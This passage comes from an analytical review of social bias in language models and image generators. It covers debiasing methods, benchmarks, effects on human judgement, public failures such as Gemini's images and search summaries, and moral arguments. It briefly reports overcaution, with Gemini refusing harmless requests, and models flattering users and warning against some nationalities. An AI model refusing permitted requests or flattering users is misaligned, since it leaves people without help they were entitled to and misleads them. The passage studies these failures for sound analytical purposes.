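If the White scenarios average 3 along *u* and the Black scenarios average 1, the midpoint is 2, and the program moves every résumé to 2, including one that the model places at 2.7. The program does the same for gender, at every token and layer. This method is closely related to hard debiasing, the subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors, but it sets the component along *u* to the midpoint instead of zero. Setting the component to zero left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

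Editing reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the résumés had no names and indicated race only through a college's alumni network. Before editing, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This result is encouraging because hard debiasing of word embeddings had failed on indirect clues of this kind. Editing also improves on an earlier attempt that Karvonen and Marks describe, which roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

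Karvonen and Marks's edit does not change other associations. A model could still connect nurses with women, which they did not try to prevent. Their tests had no detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which an employer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

### Criticism of prejudice in the training text

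People have written much that opposes prejudice as well as much that expresses it, and models learn from both. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 identities, such as refugees, women and poor people. They asked four models whether each of the 8,094 resulting statements was true, wording each one both as a right the group has (for example, that poor people have the right to own property) and as a right it should have.

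Pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases, and chatbot versions failed only slightly less often, in 9.85%. Every model failed significantly less often with the "should" wording. Some of these models had no training after pretraining, so they must have picked up the aspiration from human text.

But some of the failures may not be prejudice. Many homeless people and refugees lack in practice rights that they legally have, so a model that rejects the "have" wording could be describing the world correctly. The "should" wording makes the question about values rather than a mix of fact and law. The improvement is good evidence that models distinguish how people live from how writers think they ought to live, but weaker evidence that the new wording reduced a prejudice.

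Alizadeh and colleagues also used an algorithm that searches for a consistent set of true-or-false labels, each of which the pretrained model can easily predict from the others. The algorithm uses no human judgements, and it lowered the failure rate to 4.1%. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Writers disagree more about those subjects than about many others, and this kind of search can only bring out a view that the training text already supports.

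### Questions on which groups differ

Nearly all of these experiments count any difference between groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on this assumption, so a model could pass them by ignoring group differences. Such a model would make mistakes, as Claude did when it answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. It would lack what Wang and colleagues call difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where facts or stated values call for it.

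Wang and colleagues divide tests into three types according to what would make an answer right. A descriptive test asks about facts, and a normative test asks for a judgement based on stated values. A correlation test looks at associations, such as how a model completes "The woman worked as", without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the earlier benchmarks were correlation tests. Wang and colleagues wrote four descriptive and four normative benchmarks, but no correlation tests, because these don't establish whether groups ought to be treated differently.

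| Type | Subject | What a question might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries had the higher share of Christians in 2010 |
| Descriptive | Occupations | Which group was overrepresented in a job in 2020 |
| Descriptive | US law | Whether a synagogue may consider religion when hiring a director |
| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group had the better claim of persecution in a country |
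| Normative | Assumptions | Whether it is worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair, or one with a briefcase, failed to understand a discussion |
| Normative | Offensive phrases | Whether the same insult does more harm to Africans or to Europeans |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Whether to make a greater effort to bring one group into an occupation |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

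Each benchmark has 2,000 questions, for 16,000 in all. The right answer singles out a group in half of them and treats the groups alike in the other half. Let *A* be the number of correct answers on the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and *W* the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group on the other 1,000. The two metrics are:

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000}\qquad\qquad\text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

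DiffAware measures how many real differences the model identifies. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also reports differences where there are none. Three hypothetical models show why both measures are necessary.

| Invented model | *A* | *W* | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Told to ignore groups | 300 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
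| Told to look for differences | 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores, so making models more capable may not fix the problem.

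They also added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither men nor women were. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because the instructions made models less likely to deny it to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

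The reversed answers about occupations are the strongest evidence because they were right and became wrong. The normative results depend on whether one accepts the answer key. Someone who opposes affirmative action would say that "no additional effort" is always correct, and would read a low score on that benchmark as good judgement. Wang and colleagues accept that people will dispute these values and advise users to pick the benchmarks they agree with. Most of the material also reflects American or Western norms, and some of it has little variety, such as the legal benchmark, which rewords 66 scenarios to fill each half.

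### An easier question in place of a hard one

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) offered another explanation for the low scores. A model has to work out both whether a difference between groups matters and what follows from it. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model must do both in one step, it answers the easier question of which option treats the groups alike. Models may therefore have the ability but not be using it.

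They first prompt the model to decide whether group membership is relevant, then prompt it for the answer. On the four normative benchmarks and ten models, including GPT-5.6, this split gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations. The models' internal activity also fits their account. In six of the seven models whose activity they examined, it leaned toward equal treatment in more than 70% of scenarios when the model answered directly.

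The improvement looks smaller when the other half of the questions is included. The table shows GPT-5.6's results on affirmative action. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Correct where groups differ | Correct where they don't | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.8% | 44% | 60.4% |
| Asked to answer again, usually without bias | 24.8% | 91% | 57.7% |
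| Two steps | 89.7% | 14% | 51.9% |
| Two steps, with the right first answer supplied | 91.6% | 80% | 85.9% |

(The second row averages three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeats the question.)

The two-step method pushed the model toward treating groups differently, whereas asking for an unbiased answer had pushed it toward treating them equally. In the first step, GPT-5.6 judged group membership relevant in 96.7% of these questions, though it was relevant in only half. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method moved the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it. The method did raise GPT-5.6's overall accuracy on harmful assumptions, from 57.1% to 68.9%, and on offensive phrases, from 59.5% to 68.9%. On those two benchmarks, however, giving most models the right or the wrong answer to the first step made little difference, so it is unclear why the method helps.

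The experiment shows that a model with a low DiffAware score may still be able to single out a group. It is weaker evidence that models can tell when to do so. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 did well only when someone else had already decided whether to single out a group.

Training can improve the judgement. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B only on whether a question requires recognising a difference between groups. The model classified 88.6% of prompts as requiring it, although the right share was 50.2%, and it was correct on 11.3% of the equal-treatment cases. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in the first step. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, Llama's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.2%.

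Training made the model's answers more accurate but some of its explanations more harmful. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics for a religious education post, the original model wrongly said no but gave a harmless reason. The trained model correctly said yes but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues found such cases using an automatic toxicity score and a second model as judge, then trained the model on safer explanations. This cut the number of worsened explanations by 72.6% and left accuracy at 68.8%. The reduction may be smaller on new questions because the retraining used the flagged cases.

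### The cost in accuracy

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, checked systematically for side effects. They applied four corrections to ten models, aiming each time at gender, race, religion or profession, and then measured all four. Their score combines language ability, *L*, which is how often the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, with *S*, which is how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite:

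$$\text{ICAT}=L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. A correction that brings *S* to a perfect 50 but lowers *L* to 70 reduces the score to 70, so by this measure it makes the model worse overall.

Of the 160 experiments, 20.6% significantly improved the score for the targeted bias. The score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other categories. Editing the weights reduced the targeted stereotypes most often, in 72.5% of runs, but its results varied widely, and in one case language ability fell by more than 20%. Instructions in the prompt succeeded in 45% of runs. Subtracting a bias direction worked in 35% of runs when Chand and colleagues did it at one layer and in 42.5% when they did it at five.

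These results are worse than those from the hiring experiment, which used a similar kind of subtraction. All ten models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones generally lost the most language ability. Chand and colleagues also removed the whole component from the last few layers, while Karvonen and Marks moved it to a midpoint in every layer. Equal interview rates are also a more modest goal than indifference between thousands of stereotyped sentences and their opposites. Spillover can also be beneficial. When Lan and colleagues trained models on gender and race alone, scores for several other categories improved too.

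Karvonen and Marks measured how much their edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mistral Small 24B lost only 0.10 points from a score of 79.92%, and Gemma 2 27B lost 0.48 points from 75.67%. The two Gemma 3 models lost more. The 27B model dropped by 1.11 points to 76.18%, and the 12B model dropped by 3.71 points to 69.48%.

An employer who runs an open model can probably come close to eliminating the influence of race and gender on interview decisions today, though doing so lowers the model's general accuracy by between a tenth of a point and four points. An employer who relies on instructions to a closed model cannot be sure of the same result, and would have to test the exact prompt, job and company description in use.

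A chatbot that answers every kind of question is much harder to correct, because it has to treat groups alike in some answers and differently in others. If it is told to always ignore groups, it answers fewer questions correctly about who does which job. Training it to recognize when group differences matter works better, but the most accurate model that Pan and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5 14B, still misjudged about one question in four.

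## Effects on people and failures in public use

Correcting bias takes effort and can reduce accuracy, so it matters how much harm uncorrected output does. Some of the harm is direct, as when a program scores a résumé lower because of the applicant's name. A broader argument for correction is that people absorb a model's biases and pass them on. Three studies published in 2024 and 2025 tested this on people, but with pictures and computer judgements rather than written text.

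### From people to a machine and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested the whole feedback loop between people and AI in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. First, 50 people viewed sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

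The researchers retrained the network on other answers to find out why it exaggerated the bias. Bias here means the share of "more sad" answers minus 50%.

| Answers used for training | Correct answers | Bias in the answers | Bias of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
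| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The noisier the answers, the more the network amplified the same small bias. In the last row, the answers have nothing to do with the faces, so the network's best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. Always answering "more sad" matches 53% of the training answers, while answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Always picking a language model's most likely word amplifies bias in the same way. If this carries over to text, amplification should be worst where the text gives few clues about a person, such as only a job title.

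Next, 50 new people did the task 300 times with the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last of six blocks, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

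Other groups of 50 saw the network's answers under a false label, or answers that people had given.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI gave them | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person gave them | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI gave them | 49.0% | 54.6% |

A fourth group saw people's answers, correctly labelled, and showed no significant change. So both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI contributed. When the other answer disagreed with theirs, participants switched 33% of the time if it came from a correctly labelled AI and 11% if it came from a correctly labelled person. Glickman and Sharot point out that switching more often for the AI can be rational if people have reason to think it is better at the task.

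In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After they worked with a program whose answers averaged 25 points too high, their own estimates went from 0.6 points too high on average to 2.7. After they worked with an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the two programs influenced them about equally.

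The result for the accurate program supports correcting false patterns, since people seem to learn from accurate output as readily as from inaccurate output. It does not directly support departing from the facts to achieve equal representation, because that program always gave the true percentage.

### Pictures of people at work

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, because sad faces and moving dots have little to do with prejudice. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Men of all races make up 44.3% of US financial managers, according to the statistics they cite, so White men's share of the images was nearly twice the share of all men in the job.

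In this experiment, which had 100 participants, people repeatedly picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Participants then saw the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

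More than half of US financial managers are women, so the statistics also suggest that the most common kind is a White woman. Participants picked the White woman only 14.9% of the time before seeing the images and 14.4% afterwards. Their initial stereotype was probably wrong, and the images strengthened it.

Corrected images can have the opposite effect. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered experiments with US participants recruited online, with a planned sample of 135 people per comparison. In the gender experiment, participants saw six images of accountants, mathematicians or tailors, showing either six men or three men and three women. They noted each person's apparent age, gender and race, then estimated what percentage of people in that occupation in the United States are men. Another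 135 people answered the same question without seeing images.

Compared with people who saw no images, those who saw the balanced set gave lower estimates and those who saw the all-male set gave higher ones. In the other experiments, participants estimated what share of chefs, dietitians or journalists are White, what share of Middle Eastern men have beards, and what share of Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Varied images lowered the estimates in all three. Stereotyped images raised the estimates for beards and head coverings but did not significantly change those for race.

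The all-male sets were close to the generator's normal output. In AlDahoul and colleagues' larger sample, women were 9.3% of the accountants, 4.3% of the mathematicians and 0.6% of the tailors. At that rate, a user who asked for six accountants would get six men about 56% of the time (0.907⁶).

AlDahoul and colleagues describe a lower estimate as less bias, but they did not compare the estimates with the true shares. Suppose people guess that 60% of an occupation are men, and balanced images lower the guess to 50%. Measured against an equal split, the images reduced bias whatever the true share is. But the new guess is more accurate if the true share is 45% and less accurate if it is 75%.

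The experiment may also overstate how much people's beliefs changed. Participants estimated the share of men just after recording the gender of six accountants, and some may have treated the images as a hint. Telling them that an artist had made the images, rather than an AI, made no significant difference. That differs from the experiment with faces, perhaps because people expect an AI to judge faces well but have no reason to think it knows more than an artist about who becomes an accountant.

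Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied the stereotype that women are younger than men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but women appeared younger in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models had learned the same association from text. In one of them, GPT-2 Large, the correlation between association with men and association with old age was 0.87 across 3,495 social categories.

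They then tested the effect of image searches on 459 people from a nationally representative US sample. Some participants searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded one image for each and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving their estimates. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

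The searches probably did not cause most of that gap. Participants chose which picture to upload, so someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female could have picked a young woman to match. The control group is a better comparison because its members also said which gender they thought was more common in each occupation. They estimated that people in mostly female occupations were 2.15 years younger than people in mostly male ones. Searching for images widened this gap by 0.84 years.

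The evidence about hiring is weaker. Across the 54 occupations, control participants tended to recommend hiring younger people for occupations they associated with women (a correlation of 0.58). These participants had not searched for pictures of any occupation, so the correlation reflects an existing stereotype rather than an effect of the search results.

All of these experiments measured people's judgements during exposure or soon afterwards. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts. A six-percentage-point shift that disappears within an hour would matter much less than one that builds over years of use. Even a brief effect could matter, though, if it reaches someone about to make a hiring decision.

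### From pictures to text

Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. In résumés for the same occupations, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 20 years, that adds up to a gap of 0.8 points, enough to matter only in a close ranking. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The experiment shows what a recruiter using the model might receive, but not whether reading such résumés would change the recruiter's beliefs.

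*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes research that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. In that research, flattering answers from chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else, and also made them trust the models more.

Cheng and colleagues studied flattery, not group bias. Si and colleagues tested models on similar requests for advice and found that the models blamed men more than women for the same conduct. If lenient answers make users less willing to apologise, this difference could affect how men and women behave after an argument. That is only a guess, but researchers could test it by randomly giving people the harsher or the milder answer.

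Results from pictures may not apply to text. A photograph of an accountant usually shows someone who looks like a man or a woman, while a paragraph about an accountant can leave gender out, as many of the models' animal stories did, so a reader may learn less from a single paragraph about who does a job. But text can also state a stereotype outright or give reasons for it, which a portrait cannot do.

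### Google Translate's second answer

Public failures have occurred both when developers left a bias alone and when they corrected it badly. In one of the earliest well-known cases, developers had left the bias uncorrected, and Google Translate rendered Turkish sentences that don't specify gender as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse."

In December 2018, James Kuczmarski, a product manager at Google, announced that Google Translate would now show both a feminine and a masculine translation for a Turkish sentence like this. The system first checked whether the sentence did not specify gender, then produced both versions, and showed them only if they passed a quality check.

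In 2020, Melvin Johnson of Google reported that this system had missed up to 40% of the sentences that should have had two translations. A new version produced one translation, rewrote it with the other gender, and checked that nothing else had changed. Google also extended it to translations into English from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian.

Offering both a feminine and a masculine translation is an unusually good correction because nobody has to decide what share of doctors ought to be women. Both translations are faithful to the Turkish, and the user, who may know the person, can choose. But this works only for short texts. A story with ten characters of unspecified gender would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions, so a translator of longer texts has to choose pronouns some other way, such as by using context or the singular "they".

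### Gemini's soldiers of 1943

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that its new image tool produced historically inaccurate images of people. When they asked for German soldiers of 1943, for example, some of the results showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Within days, Google stopped the tool from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then in charge of Google Search, explained the failure on February 23. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because users all over the world who ask for a picture of football players probably don't want to see players of only one ethnicity. But according to Raghavan, the tuning did not allow for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

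The tool therefore produced the soldiers by applying a correction without regard to context. Varying the people makes sense for football players, because the request leaves their ethnicity open, but a request about a particular army in a particular year largely determines it. The tool lacked difference awareness. The refusals were a separate fault, since a model can refuse too much without favouring any group.

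Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail, but a correction built by AlDahoul and colleagues shows how such a mistake can happen. GPT-4 reads each request before it goes to the image generator. If the request mentions a profession but no race or gender, GPT-4 adds them at random. Its instructions tell it to look for a country, nationality or ethnicity, but not for a date. A request for "a medieval knight" would therefore probably have a random race and gender added. That would suit a request for a modern accountant, but the instructions don't distinguish between the two requests.

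Google could have avoided the historically inaccurate images of soldiers by leaving its image tool uncorrected, but the tool would then probably have produced skewed images for ordinary requests, as Stable Diffusion did for financial managers. The episode is evidence against applying one rule to every request, but it does not show that all correction is harmful.

### An Italian and an Algerian

In August 2026, Google faced the opposite complaint. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) describes a video in which the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout typed "I am alone with an Italian" into Google. The AI summary above the search results suggested that she enjoy the Italian's charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave the numbers for calling the police or texting the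 emergency services in case of danger.

Saliou repeated and extended the test for the French news site Next, using Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three seemed to favour the Western nationalities tested and disfavour several African ones, though to different degrees. All three also treated Gitans, a Roma group, as dangerous by default. The problem was therefore not limited to Google or its search summaries.

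Even a real difference in crime rates between groups would not justify the summary. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 men of one nationality would attack someone in this situation, and two in 10,000 of another. The second group would be twice as dangerous, but 99.98% of its members would be harmless, compared with 99.99% of the first. Advice to keep the police number at hand would be about equally useful in both cases.

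Google seems to have responded quickly. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, reported by August 25 that the company had corrected its AI search after answers that linked Muslims and certain nationalities with danger. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, reports that Google admitted the results were not what they should be. Within days, it adds, the same searches produced neutral answers that asked for more context. (It dates the admission to August 20, three days before Saliou dates the comedian's discovery, so at least one of the dates must be wrong.)

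This was mainly a failure to correct bias, even though the companies had spent years training their models against prejudice. Treating the two nationalities alike loses almost no useful information here, so this correction is much easier to justify than the one that produced the soldiers. But a neutral answer to the sentences in a viral video doesn't show that Google removed the association.

A month later, the same kind of summary offered a blogger comfort for an imaginary break-up, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Google a complètement perdu la tête »*. The blogger had been looking for old tweets about a basketball meme, and the AI apparently mistook the search terms for an account of the blogger's own life. This failure had nothing to do with social groups.

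The same mistake could have contributed to the warning about the Algerian, since many people who type a sentence into a search engine are not asking for help. If the comedian had tried only the second sentence, the answer might have looked like ordinary overcaution. But the answer was much milder with one word changed, which points to nationality as a cause. Still, one pair of answers could differ by chance, so repeated tests like Saliou's are stronger evidence than the original video.

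### What cases cannot show about frequency

These episodes don't show how often such failures happen, because people share the most striking answers and nobody outside the company knows how many answers there were in total. If one answer in a million were this bad, a service that gave a billion answers would still produce a thousand bad ones. To estimate the rate, researchers need to choose a sample of requests before seeing the answers.

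Public cases are also a misleading guide to which failures are most common. Anyone can see from a single image that a Black soldier in a German uniform of 1943 is historically implausible, but one picture of a male accountant looks normal, and the bias appears only when someone counts hundreds of such pictures. Crude corrections are therefore more likely to cause a scandal than uncorrected patterns of the same size. The comedian could expose an uncorrected pattern because it was easy to try both versions of the sentence, whereas a job applicant who lost a point because of a name would see only the rejection.

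## Moral arguments about correcting accurate patterns

If a program marks an applicant down for a name that has no bearing on the job, correcting the program would make it both more accurate and fairer. The same is true of other false patterns, such as the association of women with youth that Guilbeault and colleagues found in language models, which could be removed without disadvantaging anyone.

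It is harder to decide whether to correct a pattern a model has learned when the pattern is accurate. Most nurses are women, and the average Black American has less wealth than the average White American. Past injustice helps explain the gap in wealth and perhaps the one in nursing. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether such injustice is a reason not to act on these facts. Most of their examples concern loans, jobs and prisons, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a chatbot.

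### Injustice in accurate data

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman distinguishes data that injustice has made inaccurate from data that accurately record its results. When managers underrate women, personnel files make women look like worse employees than they are. When police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, arrest records exaggerate racial differences in crime. In both examples, more accurate data would give fairer predictions.

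More accurate data would not help a pupil who learned less because their school was unjustly underfunded, since a test showing that the pupil has fewer skills would be correct. Hellman expects inaccurate data to become less of a problem as collection improves. Accurate records of injustice would then make up a growing share of the remaining problem.

Hellman argues that relying on such records can compound the injustice, meaning that it makes a victim of past injustice worse off by acting on that injustice or its effects. The argument runs roughly as follows:

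1. Some people have fewer skills, less money or worse health because others treated them unjustly.
2. Anyone who takes that injustice or its direct effects as a reason for a decision, and so deepens the harm, bears some responsibility for deepening it.
3. Bearing that responsibility counts morally against the decision, beyond the harm it does.
4. Therefore, there is a moral reason against some decisions that rest on perfectly accurate data.

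Invented examples illustrate the principle. Amy's partner abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more. The insurer uses the abuse itself as its reason. Aliyah lacks the skills that employers want because she went to an unjustly underfunded school. An employer who rejects her acts only on an effect of the injustice, but Hellman still assigns the employer some responsibility, because employers choose their criteria and how much weight to give each one.

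Darnell wants a mortgage, but he earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. His lender knows that judging people by income disadvantages Black applicants, so it has a program find other predictors of repayment. The program picks credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can damage a person's credit and chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination can damage health, so using these predictors instead of income can still penalize Darnell for the effects of discrimination.

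Hellman's principle gives a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone is justified in leaving an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive after suffering abuse and leaving adds to the partner's harm. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge more. If only one insurer held back, it would lose customers to its competitors, so a law may have to bind them all. Hellman cites research that counted 42 US states with laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind. For Aliyah and Darnell, the principle may matter only when the decision is close.

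The insurer knows what happened to Amy, but a lender rarely knows why an applicant is poor. Hellman answers that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason weakens as the link to injustice becomes less likely. Anyone who trains a program on data about millions of people will have only uncertain evidence of that link, because data sets seldom record who wronged whom.

### Inequality that follows race or sex

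Benjamin Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, also objects to relying on accurate predictions alone, but leaves each person's history out of the argument. Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, is concerned with patterned inequality, which is inequality that follows lines of race, sex or another socially salient identity:

1. Patterned inequality causes suffering and injustice that an equally large inequality without the pattern would not cause.
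2. Where the pattern exists, choosing people by accurately measured merit tends to reproduce it.
3. Therefore, there is a moral reason against choosing by merit alone, even when every judgment of merit is correct.

The premise about suffering relies on several mechanisms, including the self-confirming stereotype. When a visible trait such as race correlates with skill, employers use it to guess who is skilled. Members of the group judged less skilled then expect rejection and have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the guess more accurate. Segregation also does harm, because people whose friends and relatives are out of work have fewer people to tell them about jobs. Stigma affects how the public responds to a group's problems as well, and Eidelson contrasts the reaction to crack in Black communities with the reaction to opioids in White ones.

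The premise about merit would hold even for an employer who could see the future. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people who would do a job best come from a disadvantaged group that makes up half the population. That employer would hire exactly those 30 from the group, which would stay under-represented. A real hiring program would probably select fewer, perhaps 20, because the group's best candidates have less in common with people who succeeded in the past and so look riskier.

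Eidelson's argument depends on what the pattern does now, so it would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. It also depends on the remedy working. If a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the racial pattern could deepen. In that case, Eidelson would favour the stricter rules even though they mean fewer loans for Black applicants.

### Where the accounts disagree

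Hellman and Eidelson agree about many ordinary cases, such as a hiring test that Black applicants fail more often because of worse schooling. The table shows some cases where their main arguments support different conclusions. The entries for the White applicant and for Hellman on the risky loan are inferences from the two accounts.

| Case | Does it compound injustice? | Does it worsen patterned inequality? |
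|---|---|---|
| An employer sets an unnecessary minimum height, which excludes more women than men | No, because injustice did not make women shorter | Yes |
| A prison denies early release because of a personality test on which childhood abuse worsened the result | Yes | Only if such results follow race or another salient identity |
| An employer rejects a White applicant from an unjustly underfunded school | Yes | Not the racial pattern |
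| An employer rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of an average for Black applicants | No, if the immigrant has suffered little injustice | Yes |
| A bank refuses a loan that would probably end in default | Only if the refusal leaves the applicant worse off | No, if defaults would deepen the pattern |

The row about height comes from a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted a claim that a minimum height for prison guards was sex discrimination. Hellman acknowledges that not every case of this kind compounds an injustice, so the principle can explain only part of discrimination law.

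The White applicant may be as poor as Aliyah, and for the same reason. Eidelson accepts that discrimination law gives no similar help to some people who are just as badly off. On this view, the law helps particular people because doing so breaks up a harmful pattern. That may justify a policy, but it doesn't address the White applicant's personal complaint about not being helped.

### Is compounding a separate wrong?

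Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, which is a reason not to burden her further, whatever caused her situation. The insurer may also seem to treat domestic abuse as acceptable by reducing it to a number in a pricing formula. Eidelson argues that these two concerns leave nothing for Hellman's principle to explain.

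The personality test is meant to show this. The prison uses it only to assess the risk of violence, and would use it even in a world without child abuse. If two prisoners get the same result, one because of childhood abuse and the other because of bad luck, and they are equally badly off and equally dangerous, Eidelson thinks the prison owes them the same. Hellman could answer that the prison is still using the effects of abuse against a victim, but Eidelson replies that the abuse plays no part in the prison's reasoning.

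Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher at Aarhus University, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to the summary in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023), he holds that compounding injustice is often wrong, but only because it is disrespectful or disproportionately burdens people already disadvantaged by injustice. Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* makes the related argument that a duty not to further harm people who are unjustly worse off explains the examples better. It allows that a duty not to implicate oneself in injustice may also play a part.

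In a variation on Amy's case, suppose that the insurer charges two abused women the same extra amount, one because abuse predicts an early death and the other because of an inherited heart condition. Both have suffered the same injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty protects them equally, while Hellman's principle gives the insurer an additional reason not to charge the first woman more. Many people would probably find her treatment more troubling, but that could be because charging extra for abuse seems callous, which would count as disrespect.

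In a published reply to Eidelson, Hellman agreed that patterned inequality does serious harm but denied that it fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction. Eidelson reports that Hellman still sees a wrong in compounding itself, and thinks the two of them may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson responds that people should test the general principles behind their intuitions as well as their reactions to single cases.

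That seems right, and it makes Hellman's principle look less secure than the examples suggest, because in each one someone is badly off for reasons that also matter under the rival accounts. The disagreement still matters to a developer, who would need to know different things to apply each account: what caused a pattern for Hellman's, what acting on it will do for Eidelson's, and who is already unjustly worse off for Lippert-Rasmussen's. Nobody can trace the causes of every association in a language model, but researchers can at least test what happens when people use its output.

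### Models that only write sentences

Hellman's principle requires a victim of injustice and a decision that deepens the harm. Refusing someone a loan makes them worse off, but a chatbot's story about a female nurse denies no one anything, and the nurse is fictional, so the principle barely applies to it. The principle applies fully when a model scores résumés. Texts that feed into later decisions fall between these cases. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote résumés that gave women less experience than men, though none of them described a real woman's history.

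Eidelson's argument reaches further, because stereotypes are part of how patterned inequality sustains itself. Extended to text, it would go like this:

1. Stories and examples that repeat an accurate pattern strengthen readers' expectations about who does what.
2. Those expectations help keep the pattern in place.
3. Therefore, there is a reason to vary the characters, even when the usual ones match the world.

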